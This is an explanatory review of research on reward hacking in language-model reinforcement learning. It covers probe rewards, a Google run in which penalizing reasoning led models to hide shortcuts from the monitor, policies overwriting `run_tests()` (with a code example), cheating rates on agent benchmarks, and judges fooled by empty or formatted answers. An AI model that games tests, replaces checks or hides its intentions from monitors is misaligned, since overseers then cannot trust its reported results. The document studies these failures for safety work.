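During training, all four probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model processing the policy's text. If they read the policy's activations instead, training might change those activations so that the probes scored false text as true. With a frozen copy, the same text always produces the same activations, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the research, gives this as the reason for the design.

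The frozen copy doesn't stop the policy from finding wording that fools the probes. The policies that learned to write high-scoring gibberish, for example, also trained against a fixed reward model. Prasad and colleagues partly address this with the readability checks and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the policy's own activations as on the frozen copy's. When the system used the probes to choose the best of 32 interventions, it fixed about 23% of the detected errors with either set of activations. The policy's internal representations had apparently not changed much, although changing them would not have increased its reward, because the probes read the frozen copy during training.

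### What the 58% reduction includes

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces false claims by 58%, but this figure applies only when the policy runs with the probes. The system must detect claims as the policy writes, choose the best of 32 interventions, and insert it into the answer before the policy continues. They also measured how much each part contributes, averaging over three seeds.

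| | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model alone | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with inserted interventions | 9.6 | 45% |
| Same, after accounting for the effects of the interventions | 7.4 | 58% |

The last row excludes false claims that the policy successfully corrected or retracted and includes true claims that it wrongly challenged. The largest reduction comes from inserting interventions into the text. An early correction can prevent later claims that would have built on the error and may also make the policy more cautious.

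Much of this benefit doesn't require training. With the same probes and inserted interventions, and one attempt per intervention, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31%, compared with about 57% for the trained policy.

In about 3% of answers, an inserted intervention was mistaken and disrupted the text that followed. In one answer about a court case, the policy wrote that it had never heard of the case, then repeatedly discussed the case and retracted what it had written.

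### Whether false claims became harder to detect

Prasad and colleagues compared the false claims that RLFR's probes detected with those that Gemini found. They provide the numbers needed to count missed false claims before and after training, unlike for text-based claim extraction.

| | Caught per answer | Missed per answer | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 10.9 | 6.6 | 62% |
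| Trained policy | 9.6 | 6.2 | 61% |
| Original model with inserted interventions | 8.0 | 5.0 | 62% |
| Trained policy with inserted interventions | 5.4 | 4.2 | 56% |

Without inserted interventions, the share of errors the probes caught barely changed, and the number they missed fell slightly. The total number of claims was stable, at 63.6 per answer before training and 63.4 after, so the policy didn't simply write less. With inserted interventions, the share caught fell by six percentage points because the errors the probes could catch declined faster than those they missed. The number missed also fell, so the lower share doesn't indicate evasion.

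These figures cover the locating and classifying probes together. Prasad and colleagues didn't measure the locating probe separately after training, so it could have worsened while the classifier improved. Gemini also supplied the labels for both training and evaluating the probes, so the policy could have learned to exploit a weakness shared by both sets of labels.

More importantly, RLFR gives the policy no direct incentive to make false claims harder to detect, because the reward applies to the intervention, not to the answer that contained the claim. If the locating probe misses a false claim, no intervention follows, and the policy receives neither a reward nor a penalty. The results are therefore evidence that the policy doesn't drift towards harder-to-detect claims when detection carries no penalty. They don't show what would happen if the policy lost reward for every false claim the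 probes found.

The 10% reduction in the policy's own false claims is a side effect of learning to correct them. Supervised training on examples of interventions barely changed the rate of false claims, although the researchers tested this with only one seed.

### True claims that the policy stopped defending

When the classifier wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained the claim about 37% of the time, but the trained policy never did.

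The reward explains this change. A successful correction or retraction earns a positive reward, but maintaining a claim earns none. Prasad and colleagues also trained the two reward probes only on interventions that addressed false claims, so the probes had no examples of true claims that the model had wrongly corrected. A confident correction of a true claim could therefore get a high score. This is a verifier error, since the reward probe receives the bad correction.

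The practical harm is limited because the classifier flags relatively few true claims, about 1.3 per answer compared with 9.6 false ones. With a less precise classifier, the same policy would withdraw many more true claims.

Early in training, the policy also favored retracting errors, the easier intervention, over fixing them. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted 50% of detected errors, up from 13%, while the share it fixed fell from 4% to 3%. Prasad and colleagues used an adjustable penalty to keep retractions near 40% of interventions, and the policy gradually learned to supply correct replacements. By the end of training, it fixed about 17% of detected errors with a single attempt and correctly retracted about 36%.

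### A penalty on admitted shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means reward hacking, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they plan to take a shortcut, which makes the reasoning useful for monitoring. Penalizing the reasoning encourages the model to stop mentioning such plans.

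The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes three measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

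Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. Words related to hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline in the other run. The increase in hacking itself may have had another cause, because successful shortcuts can earn reward even when the reasoning isn't penalized.

The 61% figure is a drop in words, not in the number of admitted hacks. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and the total rose to 126, in line with the hack-like features of its solutions. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while admitted hacks would fall only from 89 to 80. The policy probably also wrote less about the hacks it still admitted. If admitted hacks had fallen by 61%, the reported shares would imply that total hacks nearly halved, which doesn't fit the rise in hack-like solutions.

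Penalizing admitted shortcuts may fail to reduce hacking because silent shortcuts escape the penalty. Suppose passing the tests gives a reward of 1 and admitting a shortcut subtracts 0.5. In a group of four responses, one takes a shortcut silently and gets 1, two admit their shortcuts and get 0.5 each, and an honest attempt fails and gets 0. Under GRPO, the silent shortcut has an advantage of +1.41, the admitted ones have 0, and the honest failure has −1.41. A penalty greater than 1 would make an admitted shortcut score lower than an honest failure, but a silent shortcut would still get the highest reward.

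Whether this counts as rewarded omission depends on what the grader received. If the grader received only the reasoning, removing the admission kept the shortcut from being checked. If it also received the solution, the shortcut still reached the verifier, which failed to recognize it without the admission. In both cases, the policy was rewarded for removing the admission while still taking the shortcut.

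*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, had already reported a similar effect. Penalizing suspicious reasoning improved behavior at first, but too much training led models to hide their intentions while continuing to exploit the reward. Training can also make shortcuts more visible. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, teaching models to acknowledge reward hacking lowered undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%.

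### Changes in the feature and in the fault

| | What the policy stopped showing | What happened to the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation reward | Most DOIs: from 54% to 14% of references | Invalid references fell from 6.2 to 5.9 per answer |
| RLFR | Its defense of wrongly flagged true claims: from 37% to 0% | The policy's own false claims fell from 17.5 to 15.8 per answer |
| Shortcut penalty | Many hacking-related words: down 61% | Signs of hacking in solutions rose by 26% |

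The fault became more common only in Google's run. A shortcut works just as well without an admission, so the policy could keep the benefit of hacking and avoid the penalty. In RLFR, the policy gained nothing by hiding a claim from the probes.

The citation reward gave the policy an incentive to leave out references, but the policy kept including them, probably because the untrained model almost never left them out and so training had few omissions to reinforce. In Google's run, by contrast, 11.2% of hacks were already silent at the start.

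## Running extracted code against tests

The verifier usually judges a program written by a model by running it. This is a demanding check, because a wrong program has to produce the right output on every test to pass. It also carries a risk that the other rewards don't have, because the program may change the software that tests it while it runs.

### What each stage assumes

A code reward has five stages, and each depends on something it doesn't check.

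| Stage | What it does | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Copies the code block out of the response | The block contains the whole solution |
| Compilation | Checks that the code is valid | Valid code is an attempt at the problem |
| Execution | Runs the code together with the tests | The code leaves the tests alone |
| Reading the result | Looks for an error, an exit status or a printed message | The tests produced that signal |
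| Scoring | Turns the result into a number | A program that passes these tests is right |

A model gains little by exploiting the compilation stage. In Python, a program containing only `pass`, which does nothing, is valid, so it would earn any reward for compiling but none for passing tests. The last three assumptions matter more because they determine whether a wrong program gets full reward.

Relying on a test result is risky when the code under test can produce the passing signal itself. A program that finishes without an error normally exits with status 0. If the policy's code ends the process with that status before the tests start, a grader that checks only the status may record a pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which a verifier accepts printed output as evidence that the code is correct.

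Models have used such signals in training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) lists early exits, deleted checks and overwritten tests among the known exploits. It cites, among other studies, Anthropic's 2025 investigation of reward hacking in production training (MacDiarmid et al.). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning during training. The model wrote that the tests only called `main` and checked its return value, so the program could report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

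### A policy that replaced its tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied what happens when the code can change the tests. They also ran the biography experiment with the doubled weight on detail. For the code experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming puzzles from LeetCode. A program received a reward of 3.0 for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution.

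The flaw is that the tests and the policy's code share a *namespace*, the table in which Python records what each name refers to. If the code defines another function with the same name, the new definition replaces the old one. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def run_tests():                 # the environment's tests
    assert Solution().median([1, 3], [2]) == 2

class Solution:                  # the policy's code starts here
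    def median(self, a, b):
        return 0                 # wrong answer

def run_tests():                 # replaces the real tests
    pass

run_tests()                      # the environment's call: no error
```

The last line runs the policy's empty function, so nothing fails and the wrong program earns a reward of 3.5. Trained policies got wrong programs rewarded by writing an empty function, printing the test values without checking them, or writing tests that agreed with their own wrong solutions.

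The same researchers had built a first version of this environment in 2025, in which the policy learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its responses to test problems were wrong programs that passed only because they had replaced the tests. Another 14% were correct programs that also replaced the tests. The rate was about 0% both for the untrained model and for a model trained without the loophole.

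The 2026 experiments are longer, at 400 steps, with ten runs per condition and a different main measure. Wong and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if correctness collapses. By that measure, all ten runs without a monitor hacked. The 79% is a share of responses in the first version, so it doesn't give the rate in the later one. The early onset is at least compatible with the new paper, where Wong and colleagues treat the first 20 steps as preceding hacking.

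Earlier experiments, including the one by MacDiarmid and others, had used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to encourage hacking. Wong and colleagues used none of these, but their model occasionally tried to hack even before training, which gave training something to reinforce. In the first version, the untrained model replaced the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. With 256 responses per step, that is about one attempt every four steps, or 18 in the first 80 steps.

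A response that replaces the tests earns no more reward than an honest solution, so training reinforces the exploit most strongly on hard problems, where honest solutions usually fail. Suppose one response in a group of 16 replaces the tests and every response compiles. If the other 15 fail, the response that replaced the tests gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If three others solve the problem, all four passing responses get +1.73. If all 15 others solve it, every advantage is zero.

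Wong and colleagues tested this by changing the difficulty of the training problems. The policy initially solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. It hacked in all ten runs on the hard set but only six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Continuing the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it. If difficulty had no effect, a difference this large in the number of runs with hacking would arise by chance about 9% of the time, but the statistical evidence for the delay is much stronger.

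Misreading the prompt as a request to supply `run_tests()` probably doesn't fully explain the policy's behavior. The untrained model almost never wrote the function, and an empty function would be an odd way to fulfil such a request. In the first version, the researchers also tried a more detailed prompt to rule out confusion about what the function should do. The policy still hacked, but in only about 21% of responses. This was a single run, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the clearer wording.

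This case is closer to rewarded omission than to an ordinary verifier error. The execution stage received the whole program but never ran the real tests on it. The program fails those tests when the researchers run them separately, so the policy earns the reward by avoiding them. But it does so by disabling the check rather than by omitting the wrong code, which anyone can still read in the response.

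### Wrong answers that pass weak tests

A wrong program can also pass without tampering with the tests if there are too few of them. Rajan audited two sets of tasks in which models repair real software, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. Zhang reports that the tests accepted at least one wrong repair on between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks. Rajan also examined 134 public submissions by models and found inflated pass rates on the tasks with exploitable tests. This is a correlation, and Rajan didn't train any models on the faulty tasks in the audit.

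Zhang ran the missing experiment on a smaller scale, using matched training runs that differed only in the test suite. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. The stricter suite consisted of the roughly 105 extra tests per task in MBPP+, an extended version. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the weaker original tests inflated the reward without measurably changing what the model could do. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on tasks the models hadn't trained on, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75.

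Wrong programs had many chances to be reinforced. Throughout training, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and a manual audit found real errors in nearly half of those. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests. In 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program should have failed according to the stricter tests, so only false positives received positive advantage.

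These errors probably didn't spread because they had little in common. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass one task's tests, but copying that mistake into the next task won't help. Zhang found 55 wrong programs in the largest recurring type of error, and no two were the same. By contrast, replacing `run_tests()` works on every problem in the set.

The model trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind on the unseen tasks that themselves had weak tests, which hints at harm. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the result didn't clearly repeat in two other model families. Zhang's models were also small and trained for only 400 steps, so a larger policy might still learn to exploit weak tests.

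The logic checker studied by Helff and colleagues has a similar weakness, but here one shortcut works on every task. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels the trains eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The checker only tests whether the rule gives the right label to each train in the task. A model can therefore skip the reasoning and list the eastbound trains by name.

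To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list containing "train0" fails because no train has that name anymore. The researchers trained two copies of a model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming check. A gap between scores on the two checks appeared partway through training and kept growing for the first copy, but stayed near zero for the second.

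This is a verifier error, since the checker received the list and accepted it. The controlled comparison is much better evidence of learning than Helff and colleagues' comparison of finished models. Among the finished models, those trained with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none, but these models differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison still needs repeating, because it involved one model per checker on one kind of puzzle.

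As in the LeetCode environment, shortcuts were more common on harder tasks. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. More reasoning also increased the number of shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

In some cases the list was less obvious. GPT-5 wrote a rule that classified a train as eastbound if it contained any of several cars, identified by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task asked for a rule, so the model wrote its list as one.

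### Loopholes that few policies found

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can leave a shortcut unused even when it would work on every problem. The models are given arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 3, 5 and 7 to make 22. The model returns two files, one with the puzzle and its solution and one with the test. An honest solution is 3 × 5 + 7. To cheat, the model can change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A separate program checks the solution against the original puzzle, but the result doesn't affect the reward.

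Of the eight models trained directly on this reward, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles. Presumably, honest solutions became common enough that a cheat earned little more reward than the rest of the group.

Khalifa and colleagues then primed the models with solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, a common precaution, but roughly 190 of the 15,599 examples (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating. After this priming, several models that had not cheated before began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its final answers, but Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat.

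The examples also affected how the models cheated. When the primed 7B model cheated, it nearly always rewrote the test file, whereas the unprimed 3B model always changed the target. This fits the view that training reinforces whichever exploit a policy happens to produce first.

Another experiment kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats. Policies that received more cheats began cheating earlier, and two of the three models also ended with higher cheating rates. Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% when 5% of its examples were cheats. The same model had apparently reached about 60% with no examples, so the honest solutions may have counteracted the cheats.

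*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and a set of demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. A policy trained only on the exploitable reward again quickly learned to exploit it.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the scores from the faulty checkers and from a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

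EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and a model from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family each found about 35% of the new kinds when asked to look. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. But Qwen3-4B, from the same family, learned to replace the LeetCode tests in every run on the hard problems, so the environment must explain at least part of the difference.

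The most likely reason for the difference is that a single exploit worked on every LeetCode problem, and the prompt named the function to replace. Each success made the model more likely to use the same exploit on the next problem. With 26 exploits, what the model learns from a success on one problem often fails on another. EleutherAI also varied the mix of exploits and still couldn't get high rates of cheating. That counts somewhat against this explanation, although changing the mix isn't the same as using one exploit that works on every problem.

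A loophole therefore seems most likely to spread when the same exploit works on many problems, the policy already produces it occasionally, and honest attempts often fail. The LeetCode environment met all three conditions. The weak MBPP tests did not meet the first, and Countdown-Code probably did not meet the second until the primed examples introduced the exploit. The experiments on primed examples and problem difficulty support the second and third conditions fairly directly, but the evidence for the first comes mostly from comparing studies that also differed in their models and tasks.

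### How often current models cheat

In the TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The article appears to rest on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

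| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which appears to be a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report. The Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal, and Gray Swan lists the other four on the tracker.

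These rates cover more than exploiting code tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file another team was still using. The rates also describe finished models, after whatever their developers did to discourage cheating, so they can't show how often a policy finds a loophole during training.

Other tests give quite different rates. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which tied in Gray Swan's tests.

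Instructions can also change the rate of cheating considerably. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six frontier models working in teams. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before receiving any teammate's work. Of the agents shown a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

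In one environment that peralice designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. This fell to 7% when the prompt included a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but if the effect is real, a low cheating rate on a recognisable safety test may understate how often a model cheats elsewhere.

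## Language-model judges and rubric scores

A test suite cannot check responses such as essays or medical advice, so the verifier is usually another language model, called a *judge*, which receives the response in its prompt and returns a verdict. The judge normally receives the whole response, so a policy has little opportunity to hide bad content from it. But the policy can still learn to write text that the judge wrongly accepts, or to improve on the points that earn reward while getting worse on everything else.

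### From a response to a score

The simplest judge compares a response with a reference answer. A program fills a template with the question, the reference answer and the response, and the judge writes YES or NO, which become rewards of 1 and 0.

Open-ended tasks have no single reference answer, so developers use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give their judge the conversation, ending with the response, and a numbered list of criteria with their points. The judge returns true or false for each criterion, without an explanation. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds it met, the reward is

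$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. For these, Wang and colleagues subtract points for each fault and divide by the positive weights only, so the reward can fall below zero.

One of their science questions asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Suppose the rubric contains only three of the question's criteria, and the policy writes: "The pH of pure water changes with temperature. Water molecules constantly split into ions, and temperature affects this. Always control the temperature when you measure pH."

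| The response should say that | Weight | Missing part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pH changes with temperature and isn't always 7 | 10 | It isn't always 7 |
| Splitting into ions absorbs heat | 9 | It absorbs heat |
| People should report pH together with the temperature | 4 | Reporting the temperature |

A strict judge gives this response 0/23 = 0, and a lenient one gives it 23/23 = 1. A grader who could award half marks would give it 0.5, but true-or-false verdicts don't allow partial credit.

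Leniency also changes which responses training favors. A response that fully explains the first point and omits the other two earns 10/23, or 0.43, from either judge. If one response in a group of four touches on all three points and the others fully explain only the first point, the lenient judge's rewards give the response that covers all three an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A complete answer would also earn 1 from this judge, so supplying the missing halves would not raise the reward.

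### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered extreme leniency in their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them. The judge consistently accepted these responses as correct.

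The researchers then gave ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions, and the judges should have rejected them every time.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
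| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better. But ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reference answer and the response, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. It fell less on general reasoning questions, from 62.3% to 50.1%. Perhaps a judge given the question partly grades the reference answer, which is correct. Designers can't always leave the question out, because judges need it for many tasks outside mathematics.

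Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the larger Qwen model's average rate of accepting empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining worked much better. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 machine-written solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and still agreed well with people.

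Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure in mathematics, in the run where a fine-tuned judge rechecked answers their rule-based checker had rejected. This setup sends every wrong answer the checker rejects to a verifier that is easier to fool.

Fine-tuning had raised the judge's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 in ordinary tests. After about 450 training iterations, however, the reward jumped, and GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers later fell steeply. The policy was writing a single curly brace or long stretches of gibberish.

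The judge had similar weaknesses before fine-tuning. In a separate test, near-empty answers fooled the original version 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%. For gibberish, the rate fell from 20.8% to 10.6% after fine-tuning. Yet the policy trained with the original judge never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting model found the exploit against the fine-tuned judge. It may also matter whether a policy happens to write a lone brace.

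The larger version of a third judge, xVerify, accepted about 1% or less of the main attacks, and when it supplied the reward in training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to xVerify giving its verdict directly, with no written reasoning for an attack to influence. But the judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered directly, so xVerify's training for yes-or-no decisions probably matters more.

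### Code in place of an answer

An agent trained on Gaia2 found a more elaborate way to avoid answering. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference action. A program checks arguments that must match exactly, such as an email ID. A judge checks free text, using the user's task, the agent's text and the reference text.

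The researchers used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent exploited the first version on search tasks. Only the message with the final answer counts in these tasks, so the reward depends heavily on a single verdict. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In one case, the user asked which contact had the most calendar events. The agent's message contained nested conditions for counting attendees but no name, and the judge accepted it.

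Froger and colleagues added another judge check, the same for every task, that assesses the text's style. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking, but give no rates from before or after the change. They also report that 99% of the runs their verifier accepts are correct, based on 450 hand-labelled runs. Those runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, so the figure doesn't show how the verifier handles text from a policy trained against it.

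All three cases are verifier errors, because the judge received the bad response each time. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the opener, the brace and the block of template code, and none of them hides a wrong answer, since they contain no answer.

### A format that raised the score

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a subtler case, which appeared by accident in only one of 16 training runs. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained to answer HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers against the references. Around step 400, the share of answers judged correct on a separate test, SimpleQA, began to climb from about 5%, eventually reaching about 95%.

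Su then examined 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training. GPT-4o had the reference answers to compare against, but it marked 31.3% of the responses correct when only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why this sample scored so far below the 95% in the training curve. The judge gave 95% to 97% of the responses the same grade in all five repeat gradings, so the errors weren't simply due to inconsistency. The responses had headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context".

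To test whether formatting caused the error, Su had GPT-4o restructure responses without changing their answers. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, or to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the restructuring. The trained policy's score hardly changed with GPT-5, which Su takes as a sign that the policy had already gained what it could from formatting. But the trained policy gained another 10 points on SimpleQA with GPT-4o, which doesn't fit that explanation.

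Formatting probably explains only part of the rise. It added at most about 17 points to any model's score, while the trained and untrained models differed by 26 points. Su also doesn't report checking whether the rewriting left every answer unchanged, and a stronger model might have corrected some of them. The policy's invented context added content as well as formatting. It appeared in 55% of the HotpotQA responses and may have made wrong answers more convincing.

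Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line prompt for judging only whether two answers mean the same thing. The problem didn't return over many later runs. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the change worked, because the original prompt had caused the problem in only one of 16 runs.

### Wrongly credited criteria

A rubric judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so researchers can trace its mistakes more precisely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

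A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics and instructions, but its verdicts were not used in training. The main measure covers criteria that the training verifier credits at one checkpoint but did not credit 25 steps earlier. A new credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
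| Agreement with the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the late gains in reward with the weak verifier were therefore false. The pattern also held for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the wrong share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

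The share of mistakes among new credits could have risen even if mistakes were no more frequent, because genuine improvements get harder to find as training goes on. The policy also kept most of its real gains. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed near there.

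Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. GPT-5.4 described each mistake, and a smaller model assigned the description to a category.

| Why the credit was wrong | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The criterion had several parts and the response met only some | 32.9% |
| The response covered the topic but not the specific claim | 21.1% |
| The verifier inferred a claim that the response never made | 17.9% |
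| The claim was there, but not the required reason or qualification | 16.6% |

The rest were mostly cases in which the verifier accepted a related but different concept, or a list with too few items.

The most common mistake, as in the pH example, was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, even though the grading prompt required it to meet every part. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the partial answers that the verifier already accepted, rather than finding a new way to exploit the verifier.

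In these cases, too, the verifier received the full response. The required content was missing because the policy hadn't written it.

The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. The strong verifier scored about 80, nearly the same as the panel's members, so some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may have been correct. The weak verifier scored 76.3 on medical responses and 74.5 on science. Each training run used only one random seed.

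Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires. It followed the panel's score in every run, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end and gave no sign that training should stop.

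### Changing the criteria at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with Qwen3 models. They again used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for comparison. (Several of them work at Scale AI, as do Mahmoud and colleagues, so the two results aren't entirely independent.) On difficult HealthBench questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Responses late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every late response reached the length limit.

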